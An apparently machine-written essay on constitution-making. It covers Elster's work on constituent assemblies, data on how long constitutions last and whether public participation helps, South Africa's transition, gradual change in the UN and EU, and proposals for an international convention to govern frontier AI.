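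Drafters can try to move one another by arguing or by bargaining. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* quotes Elster's later view that listeners judge an argument by whether it is valid, and a threat or promise by whether it is credible. Some bargaining uses only votes inside the assembly, as when two delegates support each other's favourite clauses. A more dangerous kind draws on soldiers, crowds or foreign powers, which are likely to be close at hand in a crisis. At Philadelphia, Gouverneur Morris said of the divided country, "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." In July 1789 Louis XVI brought troops close to the French assembly at Versailles, and deputies hinted that Paris might rise if he kept them there. The Bastille fell within days, and he sent the troops away.

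The secrecy of 1787 let delegates change their minds, but it also made hard bargaining easier. Elster finds neither real discussion nor open bargaining in Paris, where the public could watch. Deputies there spoke only of the public interest. Radicals demanded roll-call votes and circulated the names of their opponents, so many deputies voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster recommends combining private committees with public debates in the full assembly, and he thinks Spain came close to this balance in 1978.

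Spain also gives reason to doubt that a constitution written under threat is always a bad one. Its drafters worked under pressure from Franco's old army and from Basque terrorism, but they could trade concessions on the Church, regional autonomy and economic policy, and they reached broad agreement. In Czechoslovakia after 1989, which sounds calmer, the future of the federation overshadowed every other question. Neither side had anything of comparable value to trade, and the country broke up.

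### Who can hold an assembly to its limits?

Elster calls the limits set by those who convene an assembly *upstream constraints*, and those set by the need for ratification *downstream constraints*. Upstream constraints often fail. The delegates of 1787 ignored their instructions to revise the Articles, and many French deputies of 1789 ignored instructions from their constituents to keep separate votes for nobles, clergy and commoners. The Western Allies wanted a referendum on West Germany's constitution of 1949, but the drafters persuaded them to let the state legislatures ratify it instead, partly by warning that a referendum campaign would help Communist propaganda. Elster's explanation is that an assembly meets because the old regime has failed, so its members see little reason to obey it.

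Downstream constraints, the limits set by whoever must ratify the text, are harder to escape because the ratifiers act last. Chilean voters, for example, rejected two draft constitutions. Drafters can still choose friendlier ratifiers, and they can write rules that favour the body they belong to. Elster therefore advises countries to use an assembly elected only to write the constitution, and to keep the ordinary legislature out of both drafting and ratification.

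Ginsburg and colleagues tested Elster's suspicion of legislatures. They sorted 411 constitutions by who had dominated the drafting and scored each on 21 possible powers of the legislature. The legislature was significantly weaker where the executive had dominated. But legislatures gave themselves no more power than specially elected assemblies gave them. Members of a special assembly may have hoped to win seats in the next legislature, so the result doesn't prove that legislators are unselfish, but it suggests that a separate assembly removes less of the temptation than Elster hoped.

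### Not knowing who will win

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, the founders of the economic study of constitutions, were more optimistic. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) they argued that people choose fairer rules when they do not know what position they will hold under them. Someone who may later be in a minority has a selfish reason to protect minorities. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan added in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that this uncertainty grows the more general a rule is and the longer people expect it to last.

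An invented example shows both effects. Two parties are choosing between a winner-takes-all rule, which is worth 80 a term to the party in power and 10 to the other, and a power-sharing rule, which is worth 60 and 40. A party whose chance of being in power is *p* prefers power sharing if

60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or *p* < 0.6.

Now suppose that one party is certain to win the first election and has an even chance of winning each later one. Over *n* terms, its average chance of being in power is 0.5 + 0.5/*n*. This falls below 0.6 only when *n* is more than 5, so the party chooses power sharing if it expects the rule to last at least six terms. Over ten terms, power sharing is worth 51 a term to it and winner-takes-all 48.5. Over two terms, power sharing is worth 55 a term and winner-takes-all 62.5, so it chooses winner-takes-all.

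A crisis creates useful uncertainty when it breaks up the parties and alliances that people rely on to predict the future. Poland's Communist government agreed in early 1989 to a freely elected Senate, without foreseeing that the opposition movement Solidarity would win 99 of its 100 seats. But a crisis can also reveal who is going to win. The United States knew in 1944 that it would be the world's main creditor, and drafted the monetary rules accordingly. Fear can also make people think less about the long term, since a politician who expects prison or exile after losing the next election won't give much weight to later ones.

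One convention can face both kinds of question. The delegates at Philadelphia knew which states were large and which were small, and the convention nearly broke up over that division. They knew much less about who would live in the West. When Elbridge Gerry proposed that new states should never be able to outnumber the Atlantic ones, Roger Sherman replied that the delegates' own grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. Uncertainty isn't always necessary for rule-makers to give up an advantage. Elster recounts that Václav Havel's Civic Forum could have swept Czechoslovakia's first free election under a majority system, but chose proportional representation so that all the main political tendencies, including the Communists, would have seats.

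### How long do constitutions last?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) covers 792 constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82. A constitution counts as replaced if the drafters of the new one did not follow the old one's amendment procedure, as happened with the Articles of Confederation. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50. Averages ranged from 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives 19 years as the age by which half had ended.

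They then estimated how shocks and design features affect the risk that a constitution ends in a given year. In this table, 2 means double the risk and 0.5 means half.

| Event or feature | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| A coup that year or in the previous two | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring state in the past five years | 1.12 |
| Foreign occupation when the constitution was drafted | 1.04 (no clear effect) |
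| A court that can review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |

Ease of amendment made the largest difference among the design features. In the model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Some of this may reflect the countries rather than the rules, because politicians who can agree on amendments might have kept their constitution anyway. Longer constitutions also lasted slightly longer, although Elkins and colleagues had expected detail to make them brittle.

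These results do not directly test Elster's pessimism about constitutions written in a crisis, because most of the shocks in the model hit constitutions already in force. The closest evidence is that foreign occupation had no clear effect on lifespan, and that constitutions written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted slightly longer. Neither finding suggests that constitutions written in turbulent times end sooner.

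The American constitution is the most famous survivor, but it is a poor model. Two professors think it lacks all three qualities that usually help a constitution last, according to The Local, a news site: inclusive drafting, detail and flexibility. They prefer Norway's, which dates from 1814 and has had 316 amendments. Nor does lasting a long time show that rules are fair. Pinochet's 1980 constitution was still in force 43 years later, when Chileans rejected the second attempt to replace it.

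### Does public participation help?

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, studied whether 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011 made those countries more democratic. How often democracy rose depends on the index used. On the Polity index, it rose after 73 of the new constitutions and stayed level or fell after 45. On another index, it rose after 51 and fell after 72.

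They scored public participation in drafting, debate and ratification, and allowed for differences in wealth, ethnic diversity, natural resources and foreign aid. Countries with more participation tended to be more democratic afterwards, and participation in drafting mattered most. They concluded that a referendum at the end is unlikely to make up for excluding the public at the start. Elster had recommended nearly the opposite, an hourglass-shaped role for the public that narrows in the middle, because few of the public's ideas survive into the final text, while the prospect of a popular vote restrains the drafters.

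Other researchers have disputed or narrowed the result. Donald Horowitz, a scholar of divided societies, said there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that participation makes constitutions more durable or democratic. Jennifer Widner's data on 195 constitutions, which Eisenstadt and colleagues cite, had shown no correlation between public consultation and better protection of political rights. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that wants democracy may be more willing to consult people in the first place. Eisenstadt and colleagues checked for this, but *Elite fractures public capture* (2025), which covers 300 cases from 1974 to 2021, gives reason to keep worrying about it, because it finds that the motives for consultation vary. In democracies, newcomers and factional majorities use consultation to justify a break with the past, while in autocracies, ruling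 coalitions use it to preserve arrangements that suit them.

Two of the original researchers later changed the emphasis. In *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019), Eisenstadt and Maboudi extended the data to 195 constitutions and found that, when they considered both, the inclusion of groups mattered rather than popular participation. They also note that three of the most participatory processes ever, in Iceland, Egypt and Chile (an earlier attempt, in 2016), all failed. *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (2021), by Gabriel Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer, is consistent with this. It covers constitutions since 1900 and finds gains for liberal democracy when political elites with different bases of support had to agree on the text. The evidence is better for giving rival organised groups a share of control over the draft than for collecting opinions from as many citizens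 as possible.

### South Africa's two stages

Elster, Gargarella and colleagues point out in *Constituent Assemblies* that elected assemblies make nearly all genuine modern constitutions, but often work from texts that unelected bodies prepared. In South Africa, one of the main disputes was over who should write the text. The white-led National Party government wanted negotiators to settle the constitution before the first election open to all races, because it expected to lose power afterwards. The African National Congress (ANC) wanted an elected assembly to write it. Neither side could impose its will, because the government controlled the army and the civil service, while the ANC could call mass strikes and had wide support abroad. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between 1990 and 1994, and the talks broke down for months in 1992.

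The negotiators eventually divided the work between themselves and an elected assembly. In 1993 they agreed on an interim constitution, under which the country could hold its election and govern itself, and on 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect. The principles included regular elections, rights that courts could enforce, and provincial powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim text. After the election of April 1994, the two houses of parliament sat together as a constitutional assembly, which had two years to adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text complied with the principles. If the assembly could not reach two thirds, a text could go to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent of the vote.

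The ANC won 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of two thirds, so it needed votes from other parties. The interim constitution also entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 lower-house seats to cabinet posts until 1999. Joe Slovo, a leader of the South African Communist Party, had proposed such "sunset clauses" in 1992, along with guarantees for serving officials. These measures gave people who could have obstructed the transition a reason to accept it, without giving them a permanent veto.

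Bargaining by threat continued in the second stage. A week before the vote, trade unions held a national strike over whether employers should have a constitutional right to lock out workers. On 8 May 1996, a day before the deadline, the assembly adopted the text by 421 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. The Inkatha Freedom Party, which was strong in KwaZulu-Natal and wanted more power for the provinces, had boycotted the assembly.

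In September the Court refused to certify the text. It found, among other faults, that the draft gave the provinces too little power, protected the bill of rights too weakly against amendment, and shielded a labour law from constitutional review. The assembly revised the text, the Court certified it in December, and it came into force in February 1997. The constitution has already lasted more than a decade longer than the average one.

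South Africa's upstream constraints held, unlike those in Elster's three cases, probably because the ANC had helped to write them and a court could compare the draft with them line by line. The National Party's old officials also still ran much of the state, so a breach would have been damaging. The argument from uncertainty explains less, since most people expected the ANC to win and the National Party sought protection because it expected to lose. Public participation probably mattered less than its scale suggests. The assembly received nearly two million submissions, mostly signatures on petitions, but Alexander Hudson's *The Veil of Participation* (2021) finds that strong parties left the public little influence on the text.

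### What an expiry date can repair

Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years, when he calculated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead. A shorter limit may suit rules written in a hurry. It makes a bad bargain easier to accept, because the loser knows when it will end, and it lets people revise the rules using what they have learned. Elster suggests delaying a new constitution's entry into force, because drafters who don't know who will be in power by then have less to gain from partisan rules. But he concedes that a country in crisis can rarely wait.

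A sunset clause can also make the first version of a rule less fair. In the two-party example, the party certain to win the first election chose power sharing when it expected the rule to last ten terms, but winner-takes-all when it expected only two. Expiry limits the damage a partisan rule can do, but it also removes some of the uncertainty that would have led people to choose a better one. South Africa's negotiators avoided this problem by applying the time limit to the interim arrangements and writing separate principles for what came next.

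The bargains over slavery in the US Constitution protected the import of enslaved people only until 1808. Congress banned it from 1 January that year, as soon as the protection ran out. The three-fifths rule, part of the same bargains, had no expiry date and lasted until after the Civil War. The 1808 expiry date freed no one already enslaved, but it gave opponents of the trade a fixed time to act, and slaveholding states could not keep the protection simply by refusing to amend the Constitution.

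A review date without an expiry date is much weaker. The planned review conference on the UN Charter never met, and the Charter stayed in force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, instead required its members to decide after twenty-five years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained political commitments on disarmament and stronger regular reviews, but they could no longer use the threat of expiry.

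Even a firm deadline favours whoever prefers what will happen if no one agrees. If a temporary treaty between Arden, Bray and Corran lapses into the old voluntary payments, Arden can wait for the deadline and demand a lower budget as a condition of renewal. If the treaty instead stays in force until all three approve a replacement, whichever state gains most from it can make it permanent by refusing to negotiate. West Germany's drafters called their 1949 text a Basic Law, rather than a constitution, because they meant it to serve only until the country reunited. When that happened in 1990, East Germany joined under the existing text, and Germany still uses it. Even when an interim rule does end, a party may keep what it gained under the rule, such as control of an army, loyal judges or a technology the other parties lack.

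## Can change on this scale come without a juncture?

On a rival view, people mostly remake basic rules slowly, by adding to them, neglecting them or interpreting them differently. Conventions and postwar conferences may be the exception. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, begins with the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats and never did. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary peers in 1999. By then the Lords had become a defender of civil liberties.

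### Four forms of gradual change

Rules distribute power and money, so the people who lose under them have a continuing reason to work for change. They also have opportunities, because no rule covers every case and the people who apply a rule are often not the ones who wrote it. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four forms of change and predict each from whether defenders of the old rule can block change and how much discretion people have in applying it.

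| Form | What happens | Vetoes | Discretion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Weak | Low | Markets crowd out state-run production in China |
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old | Strong | Low | European conservatives add voluntary pensions to public schemes they cannot cut |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while circumstances change its effect | Strong | High | Japan's ruling party leaves rural areas overrepresented as voters move to the cities |
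| Conversion | People use the same rule for a new purpose | Weak | High | American officials and courts turn a weak anti-discrimination law into a strong one |

A strong veto can stop people from replacing a rule or openly redirecting it. It is less useful against an addition that leaves the old rule intact, and useless against drift, because preventing drift requires someone to act. Suppose the treaty between Arden, Bray and Corran fixes the league's budget at 60 million and prices then double. The budget now buys half as much, although nobody has voted to cut it, and Arden can keep it that way by refusing to update the figure.

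The American example of conversion fits the prediction poorly. In 1964 Congress more or less deliberately gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission very little power. Its officials then helped civil rights groups bring cases, and judges read the law broadly. American government has many veto points, but they came too late to block this change. Once the courts had adopted the broad reading, its opponents were the ones who needed to pass a new law.

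The House of Lords isn't a pure case of gradual change either. The Lords rejected a budget, which led to two general elections in one year and a threat to create hundreds of new peers. In 1911 they gave way by 131 votes to 114 and lost their absolute veto over legislation. That change looks much more like a juncture than those of 1958 and 1999.

### How the United Nations changed without amendment

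Governments have amended the UN Charter only a few times, mainly to enlarge two of the UN's councils. The Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes" on important Security Council decisions. Van der Merwe and Hadshar take this to mean five votes in favour, but the Council stopped working that way in April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. Gromyko said his abstention should not count as a precedent, but it became one as other permanent members did the same. In 1971 South Africa argued before the International Court of Justice that a resolution on Namibia was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court replied that UN members had generally accepted the practice.

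China's seat at the United Nations passed from Taiwan to the People's Republic in a single evening. The Charter gives the seat to "the Republic of China", whose government had fled to Taiwan in 1949. Admitting the People's Republic as a new member would have needed the Security Council's approval, and Taiwan's delegate could have vetoed it. Beijing's supporters therefore asked the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to decide which government represented China. In 1970 they won a majority but not the two thirds the Assembly then required. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against requiring two thirds, and then 76 to 35 to seat Beijing.

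Russia needed only a letter to continue the Soviet Union's membership of the United Nations, including its place on the Security Council. Its president, Boris Yeltsin, sent the letter to the Secretary-General on 24 December 1991. No government formally objected, and the Charter still names the Soviet Union as a permanent member.

Of these three changes, only the one on abstention was gradual. The other two were informal but sudden, and advocates of the gradual view can easily mistake informal change for gradual change. All three also left five states with a veto. Taiwan's government lost its veto against its will, but only because its opponents moved the question to a body where it had none, much as the framers of 1787 bypassed the state legislatures. India, Japan, Germany and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for decades, but no reinterpretation of the Charter has given them one.

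### Ackerman's constitutional moments

Bruce Ackerman's theory also separates informal change from gradual change. During Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the federal government took charge of pensions, wages and labour relations, but no constitutional amendment mentions this. In *The Living Constitution*, Ackerman (2007) imagines a foreign lawyer who tries to learn twentieth-century American history from the formal amendments alone. The lawyer sees that one amendment ended the ban on alcohol in 1933 and that a later one limited presidents to two terms, and wrongly concludes that the New Deal was a revolt against big government.

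Ackerman thinks formal amendments stopped recording the great changes because the amendment process depends on the states, while Americans increasingly saw themselves as one nation. Thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain about 4.5 per cent of the population. Bare majorities in those states would together make up less than 3 per cent of Americans.

In his theory, the country can instead change its constitution through the five stages that he also finds in the founding. Applied to the New Deal, they run roughly as follows:

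1. *Signalling*: a leading institution takes up a movement's programme in a way that forces everyone to respond, as the presidency did after Roosevelt's victory in 1932.
2. *Proposing*: Congress passed the first New Deal laws, and the Supreme Court struck down several of them in 1935 and 1936.
3. *Triggering*: Roosevelt won a landslide in November 1936.
4. *Ratifying*: from the spring of 1937 the Court upheld laws of the kind it had been rejecting.
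5. *Consolidating*: Roosevelt won again and filled the Court with his own appointees. By 1942 it had ruled that Congress could limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

The whole process takes a decade or two, which is long for a juncture.

Critics object that Ackerman infers legality from political victory. If winning several elections and outlasting the judges amounts to amending the constitution, any party that stays in power long enough can claim to have amended it. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* adds that people should know when they are making higher law, and that Ackerman's process gives them no way to know. Someone who voted for Roosevelt in 1936 may just have wanted a pension. The Democratic platform that year did promise a "clarifying amendment" if the party's programme needed one, but after winning, Roosevelt proposed to enlarge the Court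 instead.

Ackerman can answer that his stages rule out some movements, such as the Populists of the 1890s, who had a constitutional programme and mass support but lost the elections of 1896 and 1900. He also points out that formal amendment has sometimes relied on coercion. After the Civil War, Congress kept southern states out of the Union until they had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment.

These answers make the theory more convincing as history than as law. It explains well how Americans changed their constitution without amending the text. But under a legal test, people should know beforehand what counts as consent, and the stages are much easier to identify once the winners are known. The ratifying conventions of 1787 and 1788 also broke the existing rule, but everyone who voted for their delegates knew what was being decided.

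### The European Union's partial steps

European governments signed five major treaty revisions between 1986 and 2007. The failure of the constitutional treaty and the struggle to ratify its successor left them unwilling to try again. But crises have continued to expand the Union's powers. During the euro crisis, for instance, governments set up a rescue fund under a separate treaty. Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier call this pattern "failing forward". Governments adopt the least that all of them will accept, and the gaps they leave help to cause the next crisis.

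The biggest such step came in July 2020, when the leaders agreed to borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic (about €800 billion after adjusting for inflation). They planned to give members €390 billion of it as grants and lend them the rest. The programme, NextGenerationEU, rests on three articles of an existing treaty:

- Article 122 allows help for members hit by exceptional events.
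- Article 175 supports poorer regions.
- Article 311 governs the Union's revenue and requires every member to approve changes to it.

The treaty also requires the Union's budget to balance. Hoffmann, Harta and Anzini (2020) doubted in *Das Aufbauinstrument „Next Generation EU“* that Article 122 could support so large a programme. The Council Legal Service examined the same problems for the governments in *Proposals on Next Generation EU* (2020). It conceded that the Union had not previously thought it could borrow to pay for current spending, but approved the plan partly because it was temporary.

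The idea predated 2020. In *The secret life of the EU treaties*, Leino-Sandberg (2026) counts at least 39 references to treaty limits or treaty amendment in a 2012 European Commission plan for closer economic union. After the euro crisis, the Commission's lawyers looked for ways to reach similar goals without an amendment and developed a broader reading of Article 175. When German Chancellor Angela Merkel accepted common borrowing in May 2020, the Commission had a legal model ready.

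In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the borrowing is a layer on top of the old budget, and the new use of Article 175 is conversion. Their scheme does not predict conversion where vetoes are strong, and the Union's are about as strong as they can be, since every member had to approve the borrowing. The pandemic explains their unanimous consent much better than the room for interpretation does, because that room had existed for years.

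Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, called the agreement a "Hamiltonian moment". In 1790 Alexander Hamilton persuaded Congress to take over the states' war debts, which it serviced with federal taxes. The comparison is weak in several respects. The Union took over no old debts, it cannot tax citizens as Congress can, and it presented the borrowing as a single emergency measure. Guiso and Leahy, in *A «Hamiltonian Moment»?*, see the agreement more as an improvised response to the pandemic than as a transformation. *European Union debt financing* (Grund and Steinbach, 2023) concludes that the Union could borrow this way again, but only if all the governments agree and every member ratifies the decision again. The Union gained a large new financial power, but its voting rules and amendment procedure stayed the same, so the agreement alone falls short of constitution-scale change.

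The European Union's pandemic borrowing may not remain a single exception. The Union has since borrowed for defence loans and for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *Recovery, Ukraine and defence drive EU's bold €80b bond plan*, 2026). Its debt was €860 billion in September 2026, up from €51 billion before the pandemic, according to the *Financial Times* as relayed by Fakti.bg (*EU discusses debt deferment amid budget dispute*, 2026). Repayment of the money spent on grants is due to start in 2028 and end by 2058. The European Court of Auditors complained that the Commission had published no repayment strategy covering the whole period (Gândul, *UE se împrumută tot mai scump*, 2026).

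In November 2026 the Union's leaders were considering whether to put off up to €30 billion of repayments by issuing new bonds. France and Italy were in favour. Germany and the Netherlands objected that they had agreed to a one-off programme. If members keep replacing old bonds with new ones, they could end up with a lasting common debt they never agreed to.

Leino-Sandberg's main objection is democratic, and she uses Ackerman against the Union's lawyers. Some defend the new readings by calling the treaties a "living constitution", but Ackerman warned against using that phrase as a slogan for whatever improvements someone prefers. His theory also requires a popular movement and repeated elections, whereas officials worked out the European version largely in private. The Commission replied that all the members had to ratify the borrowing. That is a good answer on the borrowing but a poorer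 one on Article 175, since the Union later stretched the recovery programme to cover energy security and strategic industries.

### Different rules, different kinds of change

Juncture theorists can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that some institutions change slowly and others suddenly. Capoccia draws a less sharp division in *When do institutions “bite”?*. He accepts that scholars have documented both kinds of change well, and considers it somewhat beside the point to ask which is more typical. He objects that theories of gradual change treat institutions as too easy to reshape, so that the institutions themselves explain little. People in office can often hold off pressure from below. For example, if they control the timetable, they can wait until the public loses interest and the coalition for reform breaks up, which is roughly what happened in Iceland.

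The case for dividing change by institution follows more directly from Mahoney and Thelen's point about discretion. Judges have given very different meanings to Congress's power under the US Constitution to regulate commerce "among the several States", but they have not reinterpreted the rule that each state has two senators. Similarly, the Security Council could reinterpret "concurring votes" but not the number of permanent members, and the Union's lawyers could stretch Article 175 but not the requirement that every member ratify. Vague grants of power can change through use, but changing exact rules about seats, votes and amendments mostly takes an open decision. Constitution-scale change centres on these exact rules, so it depends more on junctures than most institutional change does.

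Change on this scale can sometimes come without a juncture. In 1966 France ended a boycott of European meetings after the six members agreed to keep talking whenever one of them had a very important interest at stake. The treaty provided for majority votes, but for nearly twenty years governments treated this agreement as giving each of them a veto. Adding a veto informally is probably easier than removing one, because the state that gains a veto will defend it. Gradual change can also add up, so a series of small AI laws might eventually matter as much as a treaty.

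One can begin to tell the two accounts apart in a particular case by looking at how the change was spread over time. Suppose that a court upholds 20 per cent of the federal regulations it reviews, and thirty years later it upholds 80 per cent. If 45 of those 60 points came within three years, three quarters of the change took place in a tenth of the time. If only six points did, change in those years was no faster than average. But a sudden change can still be a tipping point, so one also needs letters, drafts and minutes that show whether the decision-makers had a real alternative.

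In *Law, politics, and the New Deal(s)*, Kalman describes a dispute over why the Supreme Court changed during the New Deal. Law professors attribute the change to developments in legal doctrine, while historians, including Kalman, attribute it to politics. Dates can settle part of the dispute. The justices voted privately on a minimum-wage law in December 1936, and Roosevelt didn't announce his plan to enlarge the Court until February 1937. The plan therefore cannot explain that vote, though his landslide in November 1936 might. But the Court had already upheld New York's control of milk prices in 1934, which suggests that doctrine was changing before the landslide.

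Governments granted the Union the authority to borrow in one decision, but a chart of its debt would misleadingly suggest gradual change because the debt rises year after year. The record of the negotiations in the spring and summer of 2020 is better evidence. Merkel had refused common debt throughout the euro crisis, when her partners also called the situation an emergency, so her agreement in May 2020 was far from certain.

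## What would a renegotiation of AI governance look like, and would the bargain hold?

Several researchers have described how governments could rewrite the rules for frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) on the scale of 1787 or 1945. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a convention that would meet at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

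### A month to write the rules

Governments would first define a threshold for the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would use AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators to decide when AI had crossed it. MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough for politicians to see that rapid change is near, and for delegates to get useful help from AI. But it has to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking control, and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest. Until then, other countries can threaten to withhold essential equipment, steal the leading models or even retaliate with nuclear weapons.

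The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel announced that AI had crossed the threshold. During that month it would host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from hostile acts, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). MacAskill has China and some European countries mainly in mind. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have little or no regulation, including:

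- limits on AI development, spending on safety, and who may have or deploy the most advanced systems
- resources in the oceans and in space that new technology makes valuable
- new weapons of mass destruction and very powerful tools for persuasion or surveillance
- ways to protect democracy and people's economic power once machines can replace workers, soldiers and police
- the rights, if any, of digital beings
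- problems that nobody has yet foreseen

The United States would probably still make the final decisions, and MacAskill accepts this for the sake of political feasibility. He compares this with the UN Charter, which he says Americans wrote almost entirely. Americans did write most of the draft, but they needed Stalin's consent to the voting rule.

MacAskill's outline sets out when negotiations would take place but not what they would decide. It includes no voting rule for the delegates or procedure for ratification. Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished research that it does not plan to continue, and considers it unclear whether the convention's enforcement and technical details would work.

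### Other designs for a settlement

MacAskill gives much more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty for an organisation that would build AGI itself. His model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he hopes this would make China more likely to join. The nine founders have roughly 760 million people, about 9 per cent of the world's population, and MacAskill concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the rest.

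The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and its members would ban frontier training outside the project. A non-member that also stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that did not stop would lose AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, and the other members could not outvote it even together. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners. These rules would be a change on the scale of a new constitution, and the treaty sets a date for replacing them.

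In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...?*, written ahead of a summit planned for Geneva in June 2024, Guerreschi and Savio propose a plan that starts with smaller states. As few as seven diverse states would design the process and recruit dozens more. An assembly would then write a charter that would take effect once 65 per cent of participating states ratified it. The charter would create a public-private consortium to build the most capable safe AI. The United States and China could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more votes than the others.

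The 65 per cent rule would stop one participant from blocking the charter, as the nine-state rule did in 1787. But when nine states ratified in 1788, they also ended the old Confederation for the states that had refused. Forty small states would have no such power over the United States, which would still have its companies, chips and models if it stayed out. Guerreschi and Savio accept that both superpowers might stay out, and argue that the participants would still gain leverage over them in trade and safety regulation. That is a reasonable case for a bloc of smaller states, but the bloc could not govern frontier AI by itself.

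Other proposals start with a rule for governments to adopt rather than a forum. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) calls for a multinational AGI consortium and a global cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts treaty clauses for a similar cap, borrowing from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group focused on the risk of human extinction from AI, would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, covers both risks and the sharing of benefits. A rule is easier to judge than an invitation to negotiate, but governments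 would have to agree on its substance before they met.

### Is AI a "constitutional moment"?

Some of these plans rest on a broader idea, stated most fully in *AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a series of essays posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. The series defines a constitutional moment as a time when people have to renegotiate the basic structures of society, from laws to shared ideas of a good life. Such a moment may last decades and may go unnoticed. This concept is much broader than a critical juncture, which is short, and broader than Ackerman's use of the phrase for changes in American higher law.

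The essays give three reasons for thinking that AI brings such a moment:

- *Radical change.* AI will affect work, health care, education and war together. It may also introduce a new kind of agent into society, possibly one with moral claims of its own.
- *Speed.* Factories had to rebuild to replace steam with electricity, but people can start using AI without rebuilding anything or waiting for an institution to adopt it. AI may also speed up AI research.
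- *The loss of dispersed power.* Rulers today need millions of people to carry out orders, run the economy and fight. If machines do this work, whoever controls the machines needs far fewer people's cooperation.

These are good reasons to think that society may need new rules, but they do not show that anyone will be able to write them. The loss of dispersed power could make new rules harder to negotiate. Workers and soldiers can press for better terms because they can strike or refuse orders, and they would lose that leverage as machines replaced them. If this argument is right, the people with the most to fear from the change should negotiate early.

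Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, is more cautious about calling AI a constitutional moment. When Gultasli asked her, in an interview published as *Prof. Allen*, whether AI was a new constitutional moment or a continuation of earlier changes in media, she said she had no real answer, though she later agreed that democracies were entering a "major constitutional transformation". In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, Weyl and Allen (2024) warn of two dangers to democracy: a collapse of trustworthy information, and a "singularity" in which unaccountable companies or governments concentrate power. Allen wants a bill of rights against the powers of AI, but thinks the United States first has to reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights. She would repair the institutions that make rules before asking them for rules about AI, which is nearly the opposite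 of MacAskill's order of priorities.

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall examines what the AI company Anthropic has published as a constitution for its model Claude. He considers the document thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerance did not bind his successors. In Hall's view, a real constitution divides power, gives the powerful a reason to comply and outlasts the people who wrote it. As a start, he suggests an outside board of five to seven members, perhaps with authority to delay a model's release by 90 days. Companies worried about falling behind could promise to accept outside review once their rivals did.

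### Would leaders see the change coming?

MacAskill's convention depends on leaders expecting an intelligence explosion. He considers the objection that leaders who expect one will negotiate anyway, while those who don't will refuse to pause even after AI crosses the threshold. He replies that advocacy can change how many leaders take the possibility seriously. A threshold also turns gradual acceleration into a single event, which gives politicians a reason to act and campaigners something to organise around.

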